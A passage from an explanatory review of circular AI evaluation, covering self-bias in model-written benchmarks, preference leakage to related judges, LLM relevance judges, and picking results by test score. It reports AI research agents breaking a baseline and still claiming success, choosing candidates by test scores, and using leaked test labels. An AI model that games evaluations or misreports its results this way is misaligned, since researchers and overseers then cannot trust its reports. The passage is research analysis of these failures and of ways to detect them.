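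The evaluation agent flagged that the project's name no longer described its algorithm. It also flagged the test, a simple game of crossing a frozen lake, because the new method and the baseline both had near-perfect results. The game's simulator scored both correctly, but the game was too easy to show which was better.

In another project, Claude Code had to rebuild a baseline called Dreamer, an established method for learning to act inside a learned simulation. It gave Dreamer zeros in place of real rewards, and the baseline performed 95% below its published level. An agent still announced that the new method matched the baseline and that the hypothesis was confirmed. The evaluation agent later rejected the experiment as an invalid comparison.

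Trehan and Chopra observed these failures in only four projects and did not measure how often drift happens or how often the evaluator misses it. Their cases show that a sound test set doesn't make an experiment valid if the agent has changed the method or broken the baseline. The final code may not reveal the problem because, as Ding and colleagues point out, an agent that reproduced a paper's number can leave the same repository as one that only wrote plausible code.

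### Benchmarks that models write openly

Researchers also openly use tests written by models, because human-written tests are slow and expensive to produce and soon become too easy for capable models. The hospital in the earlier example might have a model write 1,000 new notes with diagnoses and use them as its test set. Disclosing that a model wrote the notes keeps the report from being misleading, but that model may still have an advantage on them.

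Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured this advantage, called self-bias, in translation. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, all three translated every text, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. Xu and colleagues converted the grades to ranks, with 1 as the best. They define self-bias as

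$$b_i = r_{ii} - \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}}{n-1}$$

Here b_i is the self-bias of model i, r_ij is model i's average rank on the benchmark that model j wrote and graded, and n is the number of models, here three. The formula subtracts a model's average rank on the other models' benchmarks from its rank on its own. Since a lower rank is better, a negative result means the model does better on its own benchmark.

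For translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, Gemini's average rank was 1.222 on its own benchmark, 1.509 on GPT-4.1's and 1.457 on Claude's. Its self-bias, which is its rank on its own benchmark minus the mean of its ranks on the other two, was −0.261. All three models came first on their own benchmarks, so anyone using just one of these benchmarks to choose a translation system would have picked the model that wrote it.

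The formula can overstate a model's self-bias when the other models favor themselves. If GPT-4.1 and Claude each rank their own translations first, they rank Gemini's lower, and Gemini's self-bias looks larger even if its own grading is fair. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure preference relative to other models, not distance from the truth.

To separate the effect of writing the test from that of grading it, they also had an unrelated translation metric, MetricX-QE, score translations of the model-written texts. In another experiment, the models graded translations of texts written by people:

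| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading a test compound, because models that did both showed significantly more self-bias than when they only wrote the test. The comparison with grading alone is less clear. Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more self-bias when they only graded than when they did both, and Claude was the only model for which doing both was worse than either role alone. They also caution that the grading figures are not directly comparable with the others because they come from different texts. A cautious reading is that an outside grader removes much of the bias from a model-written test but may leave some behind.

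### Why the writer has an advantage

In Bemba and Aymara, the models wrote repetitive text, each in its own way. Xu and colleagues found heavy repetition in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeated a single word dozens of times, but when Gemini translated it, it dropped the repetition and produced a sensible English paragraph. Gemini was generally somewhat better than the other models at cleaning up its own broken texts, although most of its translations still contained the repetition.

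A model gains another advantage when it is asked to write a reference translation along with each text, because it tends to write texts it can translate well. But self-bias remained when the models wrote only the source texts, so this advantage can't fully explain it.

Selecting more varied texts reduced self-bias. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 of each model's 200 texts that were most similar to its other output with the 50 that were least similar. With MetricX-QE as the grader, self-bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. When the models also did the grading, the improvement was smaller for Claude and negligible for GPT-4.1, so varying the texts does little to correct a biased grader.

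Self-bias was also lower when the models wrote in English, a language they all handle well. In translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, it never exceeded 0.15 in size. Xu and colleagues describe it as near zero for general chatbot questions in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba, so using a familiar language doesn't reliably remove self-bias.

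Translation has no single answer key, and many research benchmarks do. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied model-written questions with fixed answers in mathematics and language understanding. They compared a model's performance on its own benchmark with its performance on an established one written by people:

$$B(M) = \frac{s_M^{\text{own}}}{\bar{s}^{\text{own}}} - \frac{s_M^{\text{human}}}{\bar{s}^{\text{human}}}$$

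Here s_M is the model's score and s̄ is the average score of a group of reference models on the same benchmark. Dividing by the average corrects for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. A positive value means that the model benefits from its own test, whereas in the translation study a negative value meant this. If a model scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the average is 60%, and matches the average on the human benchmark, its self-bias is 0.10.

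Across seven models, the average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible causes separately:

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | The model reworded human questions and the human answers stayed | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favorable topics | The model wrote the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
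| Wrong answers in the key | The model answered human questions, and its answers became the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The effects add up to more than the total self-bias, so they probably overlap. Wrong answers in the key have by far the largest effect in both subjects. When a model makes the same mistake in the key and during the test, it gets a point, and any model that answers correctly loses one.

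Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-labeling raises expected scores on average. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and let T be the number of models. If E_own is the average chance that a model agrees with its own key, and E_mixed is the average chance that it agrees with the key of a model picked at random from the same group, then

$$E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j,y}\left[p_i(y) - p_j(y)\right]^2 \geq 0$$

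The gap is zero only if all the models have the same answer probabilities. The proof doesn't depend on the true answer, so a model can score higher with its own answer key without being more accurate. The result holds only on average across models, so one model could still score higher with another model's key.

### Negative bias and pooled benchmarks

Some models did relatively worse on model-written benchmarks than on human-written ones. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B showed this negative bias in both mathematics and language understanding. Yuan and colleagues attribute the pattern to contamination of the human-written benchmarks, which would raise a model's scores on them and make its scores on new questions look low by comparison. ConStat, a statistical test for contamination, flagged DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B in mathematics. In language understanding, it flagged those two models,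 GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Contamination is a reasonable explanation, but ConStat's evidence for it is not fully independent. ConStat predicts a model's score on the human benchmark from its results on synthetic ones and treats an unexpectedly high score as a sign of contamination. Yuan and colleagues wanted to explain nearly the same gap. If they are right about contamination, some of the measured self-bias is also unreliable, because the human benchmark they use as the standard is compromised for several models.

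Their remedy, Silencer, has several models build a benchmark together. The models share a list of topics, reword one another's questions and reconsider their answers after seeing the other models' answers. Silencer then combines the questions, taking more from models whose own benchmarks rank the group in nearly the same order as the combined benchmark.

Silencer reduced self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01, averaged over three subjects and two ways of generating questions. The correlation between models' scores on the generated benchmark and their scores on the human one rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Silencer used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that models process and developers usually pay for.

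Most of the improvement came from combining the benchmarks. In mathematics with the main generation method, the changes to topics, wording and answers lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Simple pooling then brought it down to 0.022, and weighting the models brought it to 0.014. Combining helps partly because each model wrote only a fraction of the questions in the pool. Self-bias was 0.030 with three models contributing and 0.005 with seven.

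Pooling works less well against errors the models share. Silencer raised the accuracy of the answer keys, as measured by o3-mini, only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one answer in nine was still wrong. If most of the models make the same mistake, they can agree on the wrong answer and all receive credit for it. Self-bias could then be near zero because every model's score is inflated by a similar amount.

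### When a synthetic test set is sound

A synthetic test set is more reliable when a program determines the answers. In the symbol task, the hidden rule gives the true label of every row without any model's judgment. Determining answers this way removes wrong answer keys, the largest source of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found. The designer can also work out the best possible honest score before running any agent, as in BaitBench.

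If The AI Scientist v2 generated its own symbol data in the projects that scored 100%, the labels may have been correct under whatever rule it used, but the scores would not measure performance on the supplied benchmark. The people running the evaluation should therefore finalize the program that generates the test data before the pipeline starts work, and keep the test items where the pipeline can't read or replace them.

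A model-written benchmark can still support rough comparisons between other models when no program determines the correct answers. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba translation. Their bias toward themselves mattered less because none of them was being ranked. This bias would matter a great deal if a pipeline used its own model's benchmark to claim a small improvement over a rival.

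The synthetic cases also have to resemble the real ones. In a panel discussion reported in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), Hswen said that researchers should disclose synthetic data, compare them with relevant real data and validate them for their intended purpose. The hospital could follow this advice by having doctors make diagnoses from a few hundred real notes, then scoring several models on both the real and synthetic notes. If the models ranked differently on the two sets, the hospital would have reason not to rely on the synthetic test.

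## Labels and judges that come from the same model

A test made of real cases can still be circular if a model supplies the answers. Suppose the hospital keeps its real notes, asks a language model to fill in the missing diagnoses, and uses that model's labels both to train a smaller model and to test it.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let each diagnosis be a yes or a no. The labeling model is right on 80% of the notes. The smaller model, usually called a student, reproduces the labels 95% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and so scores 95% on the test. It is truly right when it copies a right label or departs from a wrong one:

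$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

A rival model, which learned from doctors' diagnoses, is truly right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labeling model's. It matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.74$$

The hospital would pick the student, with 95%, over a rival that scores 74% and makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

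Wrong labels alone don't reverse a ranking. When Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random in their symbol task, every method's expected score moved toward 50%, but the better methods stayed ahead. The trouble here is that the student is wrong on the same notes as its labels. If the labels have accuracy q and the model has accuracy a, the expected score is

$$s = qa + (1-q)(1-a) + 2c$$

where c is the covariance of their errors, meaning how much more often both are wrong than unrelated errors would produce. The student and the labels are both wrong on 19% of notes, against 4.6% if their errors were unrelated, so c is 0.144. Shared mistakes therefore add 28.8 points to the student's score, which would otherwise be 66.2%. A perfect model would score only 80% on this test, so 95% ought to look suspicious, but only to someone who knows how bad the labels are.

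The same pattern appears in real data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) scored 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using one model's answers as the key for the others. Each model used as a judge in this way overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

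### Preference leakage

Open-ended questions have no answer key to copy, but a student model can pick up its teacher's style, and a judge related to the teacher may reward that style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and distinguished three ways the model that writes the training data can be related to the judge. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, either as a fine-tuned version of it or by training on its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, with a similar architecture and overlapping training data.

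In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have included other models' outputs. The three teachers then judged which of two students had better answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks of open-ended requests.

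Let W_ij be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The preference leakage score for a pair of models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right], \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. The results, averaged over the two benchmarks, were:

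| Models acting as teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row could mean either that both judges are fair or that both lean toward the same student, because the formula compares the judges only with each other and not with people. Both pairs with large scores include Gemini, so something particular to Gemini may account for much of the effect.

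To compare the kinds of relatedness, Li and colleagues used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. The judge was two steps away from the student it was grading, but the bias hardly fell. The same-series test replaced the original judges with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the test in the last row used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These older models are weaker judges, and noisier verdicts would pull win rates toward 50%, so distance within the family may not explain the whole drop.

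The bias also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when students imitated the teacher's answers, 5.2% when they learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, and slightly negative when the teacher's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt. Mixing in data from other sources reduced the bias roughly in proportion, with no clear threshold at which it vanished. The bias was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on programming and writing.

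### Why preference leakage is hard to notice

Self-preference, in which a model overrates its own answers, is fairly easy to suspect because the judge and the system it grades have the same name. Xu and colleagues found it both when models graded translations and when they wrote the test. Preference leakage, in which a judge overrates a student model trained on the judge's outputs, is harder to suspect because the student can have a different name, architecture and developer, and few developers disclose which models wrote their training data.

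Asking judges whether their own students wrote an answer doesn't help either. Earlier research had found that models can recognize their own text, but when Li and colleagues asked judges this question about single answers, the judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as good as guessing. BERT, a much smaller model that Li and colleagues trained to tell three students' answers apart, picked the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers do carry a trace of the students' teachers, even though the judges couldn't identify their students' answers when asked.

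Part of that trace is style. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and for Llama and Gemini from 18.8% to 14.6%. Rewriting looks less useful in a separate test by Li and colleagues, who used human verdicts to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose an answer from a related model such as Vicuna than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points at baseline and 18.7 with paraphrased answers. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help, but correcting its verdicts with held-out data reduced the gap to 7.3.

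The evidence from public leaderboards is limited. AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, which ranks models by human votes.

Later work mostly supports the proposed mechanism rather than replicating the original experiment. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained students on ordinary task data labeled by a teacher, with no questions about opinions. The students still picked up the teacher's preferences between demographic groups in every combination tested, though to varying degrees. This makes the transfer more believable, but the paper measured preferences in the students' own answers, not the effect on a judge's scores.

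### Using a judge from another family

A common precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family. *DoGMaTiQ* relies on this, pairing Claude with Llama. It is a reasonable way to avoid two models sharing an inherited style, as long as neither has trained on the other's outputs. It doesn't protect against mistakes that models from different companies share.

In the hospital example, suppose a labeling model from another family replaces the old one and is also right 80% of the time. If its errors are unrelated to either model's, the student scores 66.2% and the rival 74%, which is the right order. But if its errors have a correlation above about 0.23 with the student's and are still unrelated to the rival's, the student scores higher again. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they fall on exactly the same notes.

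Correlations that large are common between judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with reference labels. The mean correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models, so using models from different companies did not lower the correlation. On one dataset, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

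Agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than it appears. Hossain and colleagues convert n judges with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

GPT, Claude and Grok, with a correlation of 0.56, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, from 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56). Ten judges built from smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5.

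A judge that makes different errors from the others is useful only if it is also reasonably accurate. The errors of leading models and smaller open models were nearly uncorrelated (0.07), but the open models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A vote among eleven models of both kinds was right on 91.5% of pairs, while a vote among just GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3%.

Using a different kind of judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two commercial decision models and found that the two kinds of judge made correlated errors. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

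These studies compare judges with each other, but a score's independence depends on whether the judge makes the same errors as the system it grades. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring this because they compared models' answers to questions. When two models were both wrong on a four-option question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so 99.87% of the time. Nobody could have predicted this overlap from the companies' names. Detecting shared errors requires trusted labels, so laboratories that evaluate models with related models need them too.

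### The dispute in information retrieval

Researchers who study search systems disagree about how far LLM judges can replace people. At TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, teams submit ranked lists of documents and human assessors mark which documents are relevant. After the 2024 round, one group of researchers concluded that Umbrela, the LLM judge described earlier, could replace the assessors, because the two ranked the 75 systems in nearly the same order. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.89, which is the share of system pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

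Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, argued that judging relevance and ranking by relevance are the same task. If a model predicts relevance well, anyone can build it into a search system, and its judgments then no longer measure that system independently. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, compares this to counting the top 20 documents from BM25, a long-established formula for ranking documents by keywords, as the relevant ones. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search system.

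Clarke and Dietz also tried to exploit the judge. They submitted a system that ordered documents with GPT-4o, the model behind Umbrela, but with different prompts. It ranked fifth by Umbrela's judgments and 28th by the human assessors', so a competitor can benefit by only approximating the judge.

In the reordering experiment described earlier, Clarke and Dietz found that Umbrela's agreement with people fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where seven of the ten possible pairs were in the wrong order. The ranking of those five is fragile because people judged only 27 queries and the leading systems were close together. But even before any reordering, agreement was only 0.51 among the top 20, and researchers usually claim progress at the top of the ranking.

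Defenders of model judgments reply that human assessors also make mistakes. *UMBRELA* (2024) argues that a model may do better than an assessor who knows little about the subject and misunderstands what the searcher wanted. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) examined documents that a reasoning model had marked relevant but people had not, and concluded that people were wrong in most cases.

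Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, make the most developed case against banning LLM judges. They call a ban a "false solution", partly because it is unclear where the line would fall. For example, if one doctor judges the results, it is unclear whether another doctor may help the system sort them. They also note that a disagreement between a person and a model doesn't show which is wrong. Their standard is a "gold" assessor, someone who knows the subject and actually needed the information. Most human labelers don't meet this standard, so they want every judge, human or model, tested against people who do.

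Thomas and colleagues are right about disagreement among human assessors, but human error is a different problem from circularity. If a careless assessor's mistakes are unrelated to the systems being ranked, they have the same effect as randomly flipped labels, which make a ranking noisier without favoring any system. Thomas and colleagues accept that scoring a system with its own component is invalid, and two of the coauthors, Craswell and Sanderson, had already joined Dietz and colleagues in warning about circular judging. The remaining dispute is whether human judgment has a special status, as Clarke and Dietz believe, or is one more instrument to test.

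In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight re-rankers, models that reorder search results, into judges and had them grade one another. In 40% to 50% of comparisons, these judges agreed with human assessors at least as well as Umbrela did. They also tended to give the highest scores to themselves and to others in their own family. The 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA ranked itself first and the 13-billion version second, while the 13-billion version ranked itself first and the smaller one second. A judge can therefore agree well with people on average, which is the usual argument for trusting it, and still be strongly biased toward its own model family.

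The human labels in this study were also flawed. Assessors had never seen about a quarter of the documents that one re-ranker, Rank1-7B, placed in its top ten on the 2021 data, so its score from those labels is probably too low.

An LLM judge's bias may depend on what it is evaluating. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that LLM judges substantially favored LLM-based rankers, but did not find a strong bias toward LLM-written text.

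Dietz argues that even a careful validation of a judge goes out of date. Researchers test the judge on existing systems, developers then build it into new systems because it improves search results, and the earlier test no longer applies. Dietz recommends fresh human judgments of current systems in every round of evaluation. Thomas and colleagues start from different premises but also need some trusted human judgments, which are expensive.

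### Correcting a judge with a sample of human labels

Prediction-powered inference makes a small number of human labels go further. The judge scores everything, people score a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is on average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyze the method for pass-or-fail verdicts. With Ŷ for the judge's verdict and Y for the human one, each equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimate of the true pass rate is

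$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{Y}_i}_{\text{judge, all items}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Y_j-\hat{Y}_j)}_{\text{human minus judge, sample}}$$

Suppose a judge passes 82% of a system's 10,000 answers. People grade 400 of them and find that the judge wrongly passed 52 (13% of the 400) and wrongly failed 8 (2%). The human pass rate on those 400 is therefore 11 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected pass rate for the system is 82 − 11 = 71%.

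Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 400 human labels. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the variance of the differences is 0.15 − 0.11² = 0.138. The 95% margin is therefore

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.138}{400}} \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 points. If the 10,000 answers are themselves a sample of what the system will produce in future, the margin rises slightly, to 3.7. The alternatives, computed on that basis, compare as follows:

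| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 82% | ±0.8 |
| Human labels alone, 400 answers | 71% | ±4.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71% | ±3.7 |
| Working backward from the judge's error rates | 71% | ±5.8 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but its estimate is 11 points too high. Adding its 10,000 verdicts to the human labels shrinks the margin from 4.4 to 3.7, about as much as 170 more human labels would. With a mediocre judge the gain is small, but it is worth having if human labels are expensive.

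The last row is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older approach from medical testing. It estimates how often the judge passes good answers and fails bad ones, then solves for the true pass rate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, its margin is wider than that of prediction-powered inference. The Rogan–Gladen estimator has an advantage when the labeled answers come from a different mix than the test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which develops this approach, shows that the estimate stays unbiased under such a shift, given an assumption about the judge that the paper calls mild.

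Prediction-powered inference works even with an inaccurate or biased judge, as long as the items for human labeling are chosen at random. If people grade only short answers, or only those where the judge seemed unsure, the measured difference between their verdicts and the judge's may not hold for the rest. The method also treats the human verdict as the truth, so the assessors' mistakes carry over into its estimates. The objections of Thomas and colleagues still apply here.

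Each correction also applies to only one system. In the hospital example, if doctors diagnose 400 randomly chosen notes, they should find that the labels overstate the student's accuracy by about 18 points and understate the rival's by about 16. The corrected figures are 77% for the student and 90% for the rival, each within about 4 points, which restores the correct ranking. Applying the student's correction to the rival would put the rival at 56%. Kim and colleagues recommend checking error rates for every pair of judge and model. With a fixed answer key, the same human labels can be used to check every model, but people grading free text have to read a sample of each system's answers.

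A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. The doctors' 400 labels alone would give the rival's accuracy to within 2.9 points, compared with about 4 after combining them with the model's labels. Chen and colleagues describe a tuned version of the method that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor predictors of the human ones. That version would give the model's labels little weight here.

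In retrieval, people label single documents, but the final score describes a whole list of results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to measures such as the share of relevant documents among the top ten. Search researchers can then have an LLM judge label most results and use human labels to correct its bias, as long as people label some results from every new system.

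## Choosing what to report by its test score

A test set with real cases, correct answers and a fair judge can still lose its independence if the pipeline keeps using it. Suppose doctors have written the correct diagnoses for 500 notes from new patients, and no part of the hospital's pipeline has seen them. The agent tests a model on these notes and gets an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. It then changes the model, tests it again and keeps the change if the score goes up. The 500 notes are now a validation set, even though none of the answers have entered the training data.

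### The best of many equal models

The effect is easiest to see when there is nothing to choose between. Suppose the agent builds 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 70%. On 500 notes, a model's score varies around 70% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

or about 2 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best model should therefore score about 75%, although it is no better than the other 99 and will probably get about 70% of the next 500 notes right.

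Building more models raises the winning score slowly, while adding test items brings it down quickly:

| Number of equal models | Expected best score, 500 items | Expected best score, 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| 1,000 | 76.6% | 72.1% |

These figures assume that the models' errors are independent. Variants of one model usually fail on many of the same notes, which makes the inflation smaller. If the 500 notes happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and that shared luck can't help one variant beat another. With a correlation ρ between any two models' errors, the best score exceeds 70% by about

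$$2.5 \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times 2.05 \text{ points}$$

This gives 3.6 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.6 points at 0.9. The shared luck still makes the scores all somewhat too high or all somewhat too low, as it would on any single test.

An agent can inflate its score more by combining its past winners than by picking the best one. Suppose half the diagnoses are yes and half are no, and the agent submits 100 sets of coin flips. It reverses every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100 on each note. The best single set would score about 56% and the vote about 64%, but on new notes the vote would be right half the time. No serious project works like this, though an agent that merges its highest-scoring variants into one model can inflate its score in the same way, to a lesser degree.

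In real projects, comparing models on test data helps to find the better ones, but the winner's score shouldn't be reported as if the test had played no part in the choice. Running the winner once on new notes would give an unbiased score.

### How two research systems pick their results

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for this mistake because, in both, the component that picks what to report has access to test scores. Agent Laboratory's component grades each candidate separately, while The AI Scientist v2's compares all the candidates and picks one.

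Each system carried out 20 projects on the symbol task, this time with correct labels. From the logs of each project, Luo and colleagues took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. In the control condition, they showed the component these results unchanged. In the other condition, they kept the training and validation scores but reversed the order of the test scores, so the best candidate had the worst one. They ran each project's candidates ten times per condition, which gave 200 trials per system in each condition.

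| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, inverted | The AI Scientist v2, control | The AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A component that did not use test scores would choose the same way in both conditions. When the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 picked it 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time and still most often chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores.

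Part of this shift could be reasonable caution. A model that does well in validation and badly on the test may have a bug, so a careful researcher would hesitate to report it. But the same researcher would also distrust a model that does badly in training and validation and then excels on the test. The AI Scientist v2 chose a model like that in about half the trials.

The experiment measures how test scores affect the choice, but not how much they inflate published results. In an ordinary project the three scores mostly agree, so the component would often pick the same candidate without the test score. But the test score's influence can accumulate, because Agent Laboratory uses the winning candidate as the starting point for its next improvements.

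Published scores can influence a project even earlier. The AI Scientist v2 shifted toward easy benchmarks, as described above, while it was writing research ideas and had no results of its own. When it could see the best existing scores, the share of its choices from the second-hardest level fell from 18.2% to 9.0%, and the share from the hardest fell from 23.3% to 15.9%. Only about a third of its ideas named a benchmark. An easy benchmark gives a high score but leaves little room to beat the best existing score, so this preference would not obviously help the system claim a record.

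Luo and colleagues found no similar preference for metrics that gave higher scores. They gave the systems two equally valid versions of accuracy and used wrong labels to lower the score on one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which metric the prompt listed first. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, and when it didn't, it tended to substitute its own metrics.

### Evaluations that keep the best test score

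People who evaluate research agents sometimes select results the same way. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, gives each agent three runs of 100 steps and reports the run with the best test result. If the three runs are equally good, the best result will be, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above their true level. Using the same rule for every agent doesn't fully cancel the effect, because agents with more erratic runs gain more from it.

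In NatureBench, agents try to match or beat the results of recent papers in Nature journals, under each paper's own evaluation. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) uses it to study how much software around a model helps it do machine-learning engineering. An agent can request its score from the scoring service any number of times. Brilliantov and colleagues count a task as a success if the best score from anywhere in the run beats the published result by a set margin. Their simplest agent, using the model Kimi K3, succeeded on 26.7% of 40 tasks. This is good evidence that the agent can find high-scoring methods when it can see the score, but weaker evidence that those methods would beat the published ones on new data.

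### The selection gap on MLE-bench

Most agents can't see test scores during a run, so they have to pick a final submission by its validation score. The selection gap is the test performance they lose by not choosing by test score. Several groups have measured it on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests. An agent earns a medal if its submission would have ranked high enough among the human entries. *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) explains that Kaggle doesn't always provide the original test sets, so the benchmark makes new ones from the public training data.

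In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents on the 22 contests in the benchmark's "lite" version. Each agent had 24 hours to draft, debug and improve scripts, and it scored each script by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and tests on each in turn. Choosing the final script by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. That is a large increase, since their best agent won medals in 47.7% of runs.

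Better validation could not recover all of those points. In the example of 100 equal models, choosing by test score gives 75% and choosing any other way gives about 70%, so the 5-point gap is due entirely to luck. The gap on MLE-bench comes partly from poor choices and partly from luck on the particular test set.

It also shows what an agent could gain from seeing test scores. On the benchmark's leaderboard in early 2026, the two highest medal rates across all 75 contests, 77.8% and 62.7%, belonged to agents marked as using leaked test labels. The best unmarked agent had 61.3%. The maintainers add the mark when a team discloses the leak, so unmarked agents may also have used leaked labels. Some contests also reveal the answers by accident. In one about requests for free pizza, a field with the giver's username reveals whether the request succeeded.

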